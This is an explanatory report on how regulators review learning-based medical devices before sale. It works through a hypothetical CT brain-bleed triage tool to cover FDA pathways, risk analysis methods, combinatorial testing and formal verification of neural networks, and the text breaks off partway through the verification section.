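# Reviewing medical devices that learn from data before approval, when not every failure can be foreseen

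## How learning-based medical devices are reviewed before sale

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a medical device before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer submits evidence, reviewers ask for more if it falls short, and the regulator decides whether the device is safe and effective enough for its stated purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices under a framework that Congress created in 1976, when most medical devices were physical objects. The FDA approved its first device with a neural network, which read cervical smear slides, in 1995. In 2025 it authorised more than three hundred devices that use artificial intelligence.

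A model that reads medical images can receive more different images than anyone could test, and its developer has no written rule that shows how it will interpret a new one. The regulator still has to decide whether to allow its sale, usually before it has been used on many patients.

### What counts as a learning-based device

Under both US and European law, software is regulated as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, as *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022) explains. A program meant to find tumours in CT scans is therefore a device, whatever technique its developer used, but one that books appointments for the scanner is not. The manufacturer states what the device does, for whom, and who will use it. This statement is the device's intended use,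 and much of the review depends on its wording.

A learning-based device is a medical device whose output comes from a model fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. To build one, a developer collects examples with known answers, such as head scans that radiologists have labelled as showing a bleed or not. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly agree with the labels, without anyone writing down what a bleed looks like.

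Suppose a manufacturer has built software of this kind for hospitals. The software receives a copy of each completed CT head scan and computes how likely the scan is to show bleeding inside the skull. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the software notifies a radiologist, who reads that scan ahead of the others. The software draws nothing on the image and offers no diagnosis, and a radiologist eventually reads every scan, flagged or not. If the software misses a bleed, the patient waits in the ordinary queue, and if it raises a false alarm, other patients wait longer. This product is hypothetical, but BriefCase, which FDA cleared in 2018, does much the same job. FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH in the same regulatory class in April 2020 (FDA, 2020).

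After training a model, the manufacturer must choose whether it may keep changing. A locked model changes only when the manufacturer releases a new version, so a given scan gets the same score every time until then. A self-updating model changes automatically after sale, as software retrains it on new data. FDA calls this "continual learning" or "continuous learning", and its glossary of digital health terms ties it to a defined learning process, after which the same input may produce a different output. The manufacturer's test results describe the locked model that hospitals receive, but they may no longer describe a self-updating model once it has retrained.

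In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA noted that the devices it had authorised up to then typically contained only locked models. Outsiders have had trouble checking this. According to *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, the agency's public summaries did not reveal whether a device's model was locked, even for an image management system that its manufacturer advertised as "adaptive".

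### The three US routes

The United States reviews learning-based devices through the same routes as other medical devices. FDA sorts all devices into three classes by risk, and the class determines how much scrutiny a device receives. Every device must satisfy general controls, which include registration, good manufacturing practice, record keeping and reporting. Most class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, are exempt from premarket review. Many class II devices must also satisfy special controls that FDA writes for their particular type of device. Class III covers devices that sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

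Nearly all learning-based devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, named for a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The applicant chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Under the test in FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, both devices must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technological characteristics, the new device qualifies. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the applicant's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

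The evidence can include bench tests, software validation and clinical data, depending on the device. For imaging software, the main evidence is usually a test of the model on stored patient scans with known answers. If clinicians have to interpret the output, FDA generally also wants a study of clinicians using the device. The 510(k) route is demanding, with submissions averaging over 1,000 pages according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, but reviewers judge the new device by comparison with an older one, called a predicate. Critics question whether this protects patients when each predicate was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier one.

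A new type of device has no predicate, but its manufacturer can file a De Novo request if the risk is low or moderate. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* states that general controls, alone or with special controls, must be enough to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The applicant therefore has to identify the device's risks and show how controls would limit them, using performance data that don't depend on comparison with an existing device. A successful request creates a new device category, and later manufacturers can use the first device as a predicate.

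High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. The applicant must demonstrate the device's safety and effectiveness independently of any other product, generally with at least one prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them forward in time. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* requires "sufficient valid scientific evidence", and FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* explains what that evidence must establish. There is reasonable assurance of safety when the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks, given adequate directions and warnings, and the evidence shows no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. There is reasonable assurance of effectiveness when the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinion do not count as evidence for either.

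Neither definition requires a device that never fails. Both are based on probabilities and on a balance, so FDA can lawfully approve a product that it expects to make mistakes. However, the same rules require a well-controlled investigation to use a test device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance". A locked model easily meets that condition, but a model that retrains itself during the trial may not.

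The invented head CT device would take the 510(k) route, because FDA already has a category for this kind of software. On 13 February 2018 FDA granted another manufacturer's De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain. FDA (2020) then wrote the resulting category into the federal regulations as "radiological computer aided triage and notification" software. FDA's *Product Classification* entry places it in class II and lists the 510(k) as the submission type.

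The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, closely fits the invented device. Such software may notify clinicians that a scan needs attention, but it may not mark a location on the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and ordinary care must continue in parallel. The regulation's special controls require the manufacturer to show by testing that the triage is effective, for instance that radiologists get to urgent scans sooner. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from particular equipment, to estimate performance and its uncertainty for each. The labelling must describe situations in which the device may fail.

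On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that produce open-ended output such as text. The paper sets no policy and contains 26 questions, by Lenz's count in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026).

### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, no central agency approves devices. Manufacturers generally certify devices in the lowest risk class themselves. For higher classes, the manufacturer hires a notified body, a private organisation accredited by national authorities, to assess the evidence and issue a certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the Union. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, applies alongside the device rules.

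Great Britain divides the work in a similar way. Private approved bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) designates and supervises those bodies, registers devices and acts against unsafe ones on the market. A manufacturer of the head CT device would submit its test results to government reviewers in the United States, but to a private assessor in Europe or Britain.

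### How many devices FDA has authorised

FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. The most recent full count of the list is in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). The version counted, which FDA had last updated on 4 September 2026, held 1,614 authorisations with decision dates from September 1995 to June 2026. Alshahrani merged successive versions of the same product, which the list enters separately, and found 1,195 distinct devices. Authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

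Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries (76.2%), cardiovascular devices for 154 (9.5%) and neurology for 73 (4.5%). The table splits the list by route and adds median review times from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the 952 entries on the list in November 2024.

| Route | Radiology | All other specialties | Total (share) | Median review time |
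| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) | 1,212 | 341 | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo | 9 | 31 | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| PMA | 9 | 12 | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

The PMA median is based on only four devices, and the 510(k) times ranged from 7 to 722 days. FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is also incomplete, because it omits devices until their decision summaries are public and the agency finds entries mainly by searching such documents for AI-related terms.

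One De Novo grant can shape many later reviews. The 2018 grant for stroke alerts has led to 85 510(k) clearances under the same product code, from 27 manufacturer groups. The maker of the head CT device would have many possible predicates, and the special controls that FDA wrote for the first product would govern the evidence the maker submits.

Estimates of the clinical evidence for these authorisations depend on which studies are counted. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Windecker and colleagues, cited by Alshahrani, found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. The two results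 are compatible because a manufacturer can measure how often its software spots bleeds on stored scans without enrolling patients or registering a trial. Such a test does not show whether patients do better because of the software.

### Why reviewers cannot foresee every failure

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible inputs. For a head scan with 30 slices of 512 by 512 pixels and 4,096 brightness levels per pixel, the number of possible scans has more than 28 million digits. Almost all of these would be meaningless noise, so a fairer count would include only differences that a clinician would recognise, such as the type, size and position of the bleed, the patient's age, earlier surgery and the make of scanner. Ten such attributes with five values each still give about 9.8 million combinations, and a test on a thousand scans would cover very few of them.

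Conventional software also has more possible inputs than anyone can try, but its developers can reason from the written rules. If the code compares a heart rate with a limit of 120, a reviewer knows what happens at 119 and at 121 without testing every value between. A reviewer can't reason about the head CT model this way. It was trained to match the labels by any method that worked, and that method may have little to do with blood. If the training hospitals scanned their sickest patients on one machine, the model could have learned to associate the texture of that machine's images with bleeding. It would then score well on further scans from the same hospitals, and nobody would have a reason to suspect the problem.

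A weakness of this sort tends to appear when the data change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. FDA's glossary, which uses the term data drift, includes changes in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods among the causes. Some of these changes come from other devices on the same list. In 2020 FDA cleared AiCE, a neural network that removes noise from CT images, including images of the head. A hospital that installs such a product changes every scan that its bleed-flagging software receives. If the software's manufacturer finished testing earlier, it could not have included those images.

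Shift can also occur when a device is used on kinds of patients it was never tested on. A device's indications statement is the official description of the condition and patients it is for. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that the statements for 565 of 948 AI-enabled devices gave no patient age. A hospital can't tell from such a statement whether the manufacturer tested the device on children.

The way a device is used can cause failures that no test of the model alone would detect. A radiologist who trusts the head CT software may treat an unflagged scan as normal and leave it until later. Flagged scans also move ahead of unflagged ones, so patients whose bleeds the software missed may wait longer than they would have without it. Such problems are hard to trace after sale. Babic and colleagues, whose work Alshahrani summarises, examined 943 adverse event reports linked to 823 AI devices.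 Many reflected user error, and the reports often lacked important context, such as where the event happened.

Finally, the device itself can change. Manufacturers release new versions of locked models, and under the 510(k) rules the manufacturer initially judges whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and so needs a new submission. FDA can also authorise a plan for future changes in advance. A self-updating model may change without a new release, and it can develop a failure that the version FDA reviewed did not have.

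These causes leave two kinds of gap in the evidence. The first is failures that nobody imagined, such as the link between one scanner's image texture and bleeding. Such a failure need not be rare. It could affect every scan at some hospitals and still go unnoticed because no one thought to report results by scanner. The regulation for triage software requires manufacturers to list situations in which their device may fail, but they can list only the ones they have thought of.

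Other failures are easy to imagine but too rare to measure. Suppose radiologists suspect that the software misses a type of bleed that occurs in one head scan in 5,000. A test on 1,000 consecutive scans has about an 82% chance of containing no such bleed. A test on 10,000 would contain about two, and if the software caught one and missed the other, its true detection rate for that bleed could be almost anything. The manufacturer can seek out more scans with this bleed because it knows what to look for, but it can't do the same for a failure that nobody has imagined.

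## Stating the claim and listing the foreseeable failures

The manufacturer has to state what a device should do before anyone can list its failures. Software that flags bleeding doesn't fail when it misses a skull fracture, because nobody claimed it would find one. Reviewers therefore start with the intended-use statement and press for one that a test could disprove.

### From intended use to testable claims

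Suppose the head CT manufacturer first writes that its software "helps radiologists find bleeding in the brain". A reviewer can't test this, because it leaves open which patients and scanners the manufacturer means and what "helps" would look like in a reading room. The manufacturer then submits a longer version:

> The software notifies radiologists of head CT scans that may show fresh bleeding inside the skull. It analyses scans taken without contrast dye in emergency departments, on scanners from two named makers, of adults who have not had brain surgery. Radiologists read every scan, flagged or not.

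Most phrases in the longer version yield a claim that evidence could refute.

| Phrase | Claim to test |
| --- | --- |
| "may show fresh bleeding" | The software flags at least a stated share of scans with each main type of bleed, and few scans without one |
| "notifies radiologists" | Alerts arrive early enough that radiologists open urgent scans sooner than they otherwise would |
| "adults", "emergency department" | Performance holds across adult age groups, at hospitals that supplied no training data |
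| "two named makers" | Performance holds on each maker's scanners |
| "read every scan" | Scans without an alert don't wait much longer than they did before |

The manufacturer has to replace "a stated share" with an acceptance criterion, a threshold set before the test. Lenz points out that such criteria should come from the written requirements for the design, and that FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI does not discuss how to write those requirements. Writing them is fairly easy for a bleed detector but much harder for a device that answers patients' questions in free text, because two good answers may have almost no words in common.

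A narrow statement also leaves fewer ways to fail. If the longer statement excludes one of five age bands, four of five surgical histories and three of five scanner makes, the 9.8 million combinations of scan attributes fall to 625,000, or about 6%. That is still far too many to test one by one, and hospitals with other scanners can't use the product as labelled.

Excluded scans may still reach the software. The software can check the patient's age and the scanner's make in the data attached to each scan, and block any that are excluded on those grounds. Those data may not mention earlier brain surgery, so excluding scans for that reason depends on staff who know the patient's history.

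Staff may also use the output for something the manufacturer never claimed. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) discusses Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, whose only function is to notify physicians of scans with suspected signs of stroke. A model that can identify those scans has in effect learned a diagnostic task. If physicians find that its alerts are usually right, Kim argues, they may start to treat an alert as a diagnosis, although nobody has tested the software for that use.

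The claim is hard to write for an open-ended device. At an FDA advisory committee meeting on generative AI, the FDA scientist Aldo Badano said that defining the intended use was one of the main challenges, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A manufacturer can respond by restricting what the language model does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the example of UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Its model converses with the user, but the product follows a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises.

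### Risk analysis under ISO 14971

Once the claims are settled, the manufacturer works out what harm could follow if the device did not meet them. Manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. In its terms, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an incorrect output. A hazardous situation exposes somebody to the hazard, as when the software misses a bleed and the patient's scan waits in the ordinary queue. Harm is the resulting injury, such as brain damage from late treatment. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

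In an invented example, a hospital takes 10,000 head scans a year, 1,000 of them show a bleed, and the software detects 90% of those. It misses 100, so the hazardous situation arises on 1% of scans. If the added delay injures 2% of the patients with missed bleeds, it harms two patients a year. A test on stored scans can estimate the 1%. The 2% depends on how long scans wait and how quickly bleeds grow, which no test of the model alone can measure. The manufacturer should count only the delay that the software adds, since these patients would have waited without it too.

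ISO 14971 ranks controls in order of preference: safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. The head CT manufacturer could lower the alert threshold, display a notice when the software couldn't analyse a scan, and use the labelling to list the bleeds it tends to miss.

Controls can create new risks. Suppose that at the original threshold the software wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 scans without a bleed. Radiologists then receive 900 true alerts and 900 false ones. A lower threshold might raise detection to 95% and false alarms to 20%. The software would miss 50 bleeds instead of 100, but it would send 1,800 false alerts alongside 950 true ones. With about two in three alerts wrong, radiologists may stop hurrying to check them. After choosing its controls, the manufacturer estimates the remaining risk and weighs it against the benefit.

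### Failure mode and effects analysis

To fill in the risk analysis, engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through the device and its use step by step, and record how each step could fail, why, and what would follow. Many teams then score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A high detection score means staff would probably not notice the failure in time. The rows below are a sample for the head CT device, with invented scores.

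| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses a thin bleed along the skull | Few such scans in the training data | Treatment starts late | 9 × 4 × 5 = 180 | Separate test on thin bleeds; warning in the labelling |
| Flags calcium deposits as blood | Both look bright on CT | Urgent patients wait behind a false alarm | 5 × 7 × 2 = 70 | Limit on the false alarm rate |
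| Returns no result | Scanner sends an incomplete scan | Radiologist assumes that the software found nothing | 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 | "Not analysed" notice in the reading queue |
| Radiologist postpones scans without alerts | Too much trust in the software | A missed bleed waits longer than it would have without the device | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 | Training; time limit for reading every scan |

The highest-scoring failure is one in which the software makes no new error. If the analysis listed only failures of the model's accuracy, a reviewer would have good reason to send it back. The scores themselves deserve less trust because they are judgements, and multiplying them can hide important differences. For example, a deadly failure that almost never happens (10 × 1 × 7) gets the same score of 70 as a routine false alarm.

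FMEA suits machines whose parts each have a known purpose. Engineers can ask how each valve in an infusion pump might stick and how each function in hand-written code might fail. No engineer assigned purposes to the parts of a neural network, and as Kim explains, the effect of each part depends on many others. Analysts therefore have to describe the model's failures in clinical terms, based on its behavior rather than its parts.

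The model's errors may not fit those terms. The first row covers all thin bleeds along the skull, but the model may detect most of them and miss only those on scans from one machine. The entry under "possible cause" is also a guess. More training scans with thin bleeds would not help if the model had learned to rely on something other than blood. Kim notes that developers have no simple way to tell whether a model uses the critical parts of its input at all.

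### Analysing the whole system, and learning from incidents

FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, but patients can be harmed even when every component works as intended. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from that possibility. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the accident model STPA builds on, called STAMP, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw the system, including people as well as software, as a hierarchy in which each level constrains the one below and receives information back from it.

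For the head CT device, the analyst would draw the scanner, the hospital network, the software, the reading queue, the radiologist and the treating team. The software's one control action is to send an alert. STPA then considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

- The software sends no alert although the scan shows a bleed.
- It sends an alert when there is no bleed, and an urgent patient waits.
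- The alert comes too late, after a network delay, when the radiologist has already moved on to other scans.
- The alert ends too soon, because it disappears when a trainee opens the scan and the senior radiologist never sees it.

Even if the model were perfectly accurate, an alert could still arrive late or vanish. STPA also prompts the analyst to look for information that nobody receives. If the software has no way to signal that it has stopped working, the radiologist sees the same queue as on a quiet night. But STPA can't look inside the model. "Sends no alert although the scan shows a bleed" remains a single entry, and the analyst doesn't know which bleeds the software will miss.

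Past incidents can reveal causes of failure that analysts would not have thought of. Mitra and colleagues collect recalls and adverse event reports for use before a new device goes on sale, including reports about conventional devices with the same function. They cite a study of FDA reports on machine-learning devices in which over 80% of events involved data acquisition, where data was either missing or wrong. The "returns no result" row therefore deserves serious attention, and perhaps should be split into several. Attackers can also supply bad data deliberately. In earlier work, the same group examined 15 authorised devices and judged 11 of them open to attacks that send false data to a model through connected equipment.

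The 80% figure may not carry over to head CT. Imaging products make up most of the authorised devices, but Mitra and colleagues found relatively more adverse event reports for other kinds, such as glucose management systems and heart monitors. A patient can easily notice and report missing data from a glucose sensor, but a radiologist who finds a missed bleed two hours late during ordinary reading may never think of it as a device failure. Incident records can add failures to the list, but a low count in them is weak evidence that a failure is rare.

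### FDA's two-axis risk grid

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices offers a coarser tool, a grid for deciding how much evidence a function needs. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives non-directive information, such as a risk score for future heart disease. At the next levels, it directs somebody to act, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

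Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for manufacturers, lists the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose also ranks high. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke. In both groups, functions rank higher when a mistake could do more harm. Antibiotics for a sore throat that doesn't need them do limited damage, while a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke is caused by a bleed.

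The paper treats directiveness as a matter of degree. A manufacturer can't make a function count as less directive by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. A chat may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do, so FDA would consider how conversations realistically develop. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists further factors that FDA is weighing, such as whether the user is a patient, a generalist or a specialist. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a safety problem.

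Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, treating independence as a proxy for the probability of harm and consequence as a proxy for its severity. The match is only partial, because greater independence removes people who might catch an error but does not affect how often the model makes one. A very accurate autonomous function and an inaccurate one would occupy the same square. Kim argues that risk classification should also account for how new and complex a device's mechanism is, which the grid does not measure. According to Innolitics' reading, the evidence FDA expects would depend on a function's position in the grid, not on whether it contains a language model.

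The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and AI developers among other businesses, supports the two axes but wants FDA to refine them. Its main complaint is that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device, so it asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also warns against sharp lines between categories, because a manufacturer could redesign a product to fall just inside the lighter category without making it safer. It wants the grid to guide only evidence and risk management, and not to become a new classification system alongside the legal one.

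The complaint about placement is fair, because two careful reviewers could place the head CT device at points quite far apart on the grid. The device is not generative, so the paper doesn't cover it, but a reviewer could still try the grid on it. An alert tells a radiologist which scan to open next, which looks action-directing. A brain bleed can kill, which suggests a severe consequence, but a wrong output only causes a delay because a radiologist reads every scan.

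The Chamber also objects to treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default. It wants FDA to trace how an output leads to clinical action, because a tool that collects points to raise at a patient's next appointment differs from one that recommends changing a dose today. That is a better test than whether the user is a patient or a clinician, but it doesn't address FDA's concern that patients are less able to recognise a wrong output. If a patient acts on the output before any clinician sees it, both considerations suggest higher risk.

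FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors focused on responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want developers to answer for safety and performance because they believe a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This matters for the grid because "clinician supervision" lowers a function's position, which is unjustified if the supervising clinician cannot check the output. From the patients' side, Ruttenberg (2026) objects in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the paper never mentions neurodivergent users.

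*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA's paper doesn't state what evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to the three legal device classes. Until FDA settles this, a manufacturer can place its product on the grid and still not know what to submit.

### Is an older device the right comparison?

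Reviewers need a standard for judging the listed failures. In a 510(k) review, that standard is the predicate, the legally marketed device to which the new one is compared. Kim argues that this comparison is incompatible with machine learning.

Kim first criticizes the rule that lets a device qualify by sharing its predicate's intended use and technological characteristics. A shared design helps predict how a pump or a clamp will behave, but Kim argues that two neural networks can share a design, and even their training data, and still behave differently because training begins from random numbers. In one study he cites, researchers trained four identical networks from different random starts. Some learned features appeared in all four networks, but others had no counterpart in the rest. In another study, researchers retrained a language model several times, resetting only its final layer,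 and accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

Kim considers FDA far too generous when a new device and its predicate use different technology. WRDensity, software that uses AI to assess breast density, has a chain of predicates that leads back to products without AI. The available records of that chain go back to 1991. Kim also finds that the five largest categories of AI devices, which account for nearly half of all authorisations, have no special controls relevant to machine learning.

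The 510(k) route lets FDA do more than compare designs. Where the technology differs, the law lets reviewers request clinical or scientific data, and they can compare the devices' measured performance on the same kinds of patient. Random differences between two trained networks don't prevent this comparison, because the test measures the finished product. FDA can also write special controls that bind every later device in a category. It did so for triage software, so the head CT manufacturer must submit test results for important subgroups however closely its product resembles the predicate. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, similarly considers FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wants FDA to update its pathways.

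Kim responds that FDA seldom uses these powers fully. Reviewers may request only the data they need to decide on equivalence, and must consider the least burdensome way of getting it. He cites a 2024 study in which only 3% of AI devices had a disclosed clinical trial. That figure overstates his case because it excludes tests on stored patient data. A 2022 review that Kim also cites is more troubling. It compared the accuracy of 86 radiology models on their developers' own data and on outside data, and 70 did worse on the outside data, a few of them by more than 20%. When reviewers judge equivalence from manufacturers' internal results, the accuracy figures for both devices may therefore be inflated.

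Performance data don't fully fix the comparison either. Suppose a test set contains 100 bleeds, ten of them thin bleeds along the skull. The predicate misses one thin bleed and nine others. The new device misses eight thin bleeds and two others. Both detect 90% of bleeds, so they are equivalent by that measure, but a hospital that switched to the new device would start missing most of its thin bleeds. The reviewer discovers this only if the manufacturer reports thin bleeds separately, which requires someone to have already listed missed thin bleeds as a possible failure.

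Small losses can also build up along a chain of predicates. If each new product can detect two percentage points fewer bleeds than the last and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor to a device that detects 90% could detect only 80%. A fixed minimum in the special controls would prevent this, because every product would have to meet it, whatever its predecessor achieved.

Kim is right that a shared design and purpose are poor evidence that two models are equally safe. The 510(k) route can still work for learning-based devices, but it depends on the data and special controls that FDA demands for each category. Those demands are fairly strong for triage software, though some manufacturers want to face them less often. In late 2025 the company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review. According to a March brief by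 Innolitics (2026), the petition would let a manufacturer with at least one relevant clearance sell further products without a new submission, under stricter checks after sale. Of 20 public comments in the brief, six supported the idea, eight gave conditional support and six opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) called the exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful".

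## Testing every case, or proving a limit, where that is possible

A manufacturer can test every input only when there are few enough to list and somebody knows the right answer for each. CT images meet neither condition. Even a single slice of 512 by 512 pixels, at 12 bits each, could be any of 4,096^262,144 images, or about 10^947,000. A computer testing a billion slices a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them, and radiologists would have had to label each one.

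A dosing table, by contrast, can be small enough to test in full. Suppose insulin software looks up each dose in a table with 40 possible current doses, 50 bands of blood glucose and a yes or no for symptoms, which makes 4,000 entries. An engineer can run all of them through the software in seconds and compare the results with the table that clinicians approved. The test is complete only if the dose depends on nothing else. If the software also uses last week's doses, each possible history has to be tested as a separate input, which greatly increases the number of tests. Even a perfect result shows only that the software follows the table, so clinicians still have to judge whether the doses in the table are safe.

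### Testing pairs of settings

Many devices have too many combinations of settings to test in full, although each setting has only a few values. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values, or every triple, instead of every full combination. Take an infusion pump with three settings of two values each. It has eight full combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Dosing mode | Power | Extra dose |
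| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fixed rate | Mains | Off |
| 2 | Fixed rate | Battery | On |
| 3 | By body weight | Mains | On |
| 4 | By body weight | Battery | Off |

Any two columns contain all four pairings of their values. If the display stops updating whenever the pump gives an extra dose in body-weight mode, test 3 reveals the fault. If the fault also required battery power, the device would pass all four tests. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of settings. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10^20 combinations, but 180 tests can cover every pair of values.

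That last example comes from *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, a 2001 study by Wallace and Kuhn that gave the method much of its early support. The display fault also comes from one of the recalls they studied. They collected 383 recalls of medical devices for software problems between 1983 and 1997, and could identify the type of fault in 342. For 109 of these, the records had enough detail to show what triggered the failure. In 106 of the 109, one condition or a pair of conditions was enough. The most complicated failure needed four conditions. A pump went wrong if it had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed its clock and the battery was charged.

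The other 233 records often gave only "software error" as the cause. Manufacturers may find simple faults easier to describe, so the 109 detailed cases could make failures look simpler than they were. Later studies of other kinds of software found failures that needed up to six conditions. Kuhn called the combined evidence "certainly not conclusive". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the study was done, now recommends covering combinations of four to six values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that it can't guarantee finding every defect.

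The finding may not carry over to learned models. The recalled devices ran hand-written code, where a fault usually occurs under a definite condition. One ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute, so a test with those two settings had a good chance of exposing the fault. A learned model's output depends on many pixels at once. The model may flag one 80-year-old's thin bleed and miss another's on the same scanner, so passing one test of a combination doesn't show that it will work on other scans with that combination. Ten scan attributes with five values each have 1,125 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen scans could include them all, but that is too few scans to prove that the head CT software works.

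Testers also have to know which attributes to list. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* covered devices whose settings were on the control panel, but no panel lists the attributes of a CT image. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which surgeons' ink marks on the skin influenced a melanoma detector's decisions. A tester who had listed only skin tone, lesion size and camera type would not have tested for the effect of ink.

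Some evidence suggests that simple tests help predict more complicated failures in learned models. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) altered images and text in one or two ways at a time, then trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four changes together. Its estimates of average accuracy were off by less than 7%. Such estimates are useful for planning tests, but the tested model could still fail badly on one combination of changes.

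Combinatorial methods are still modestly useful for finding gaps in the head CT software's test set. Counting pairs would show, for instance, that the set contains no thin bleeds imaged on one of the two makers' scanners. NIST's *Explainable AI* recommends covering input combinations partly because the usual alternative, measuring how much of a program's code the tests run, doesn't work for neural networks.

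### Proving a property of a neural network

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a model's output has a given property for every input in a region. An engineer specifies the region and the property. Most often, the region is one stored image plus every version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and the property is that the model's answer stays the same.

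A program called a verifier then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network could take. Suppose one unit outputs x + 1, another outputs x, and the model's score is the first minus the second, so the score is always 1. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, the first unit ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. A verifier that treats these ranges separately can show only that the score is between 0 and 2. If the software sends an alert for scores above 0.4, this isn't enough to prove that it will always send one. The verifier can then split the range of x at 0.5 and calculate again. Each half gives a score between 0.5 and 1.5, which proves that the software will send an alert for every x from 0 to 1.

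Large networks may need many splits, and each split can double the remaining work. The verifier may therefore end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer.

Even small networks can take a long time to verify. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested their verifier on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For one safety property, their exact method settled 11 of 20 cases and reached its 15-minute limit on the other nine. An approximate method averaged under a second per case and settled 13, but was inconclusive on the other seven.

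Other tools are faster, and some researchers have tried them on much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between verifiers. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. The contest included 18 problems on this network, with a combined time limit of six hours.

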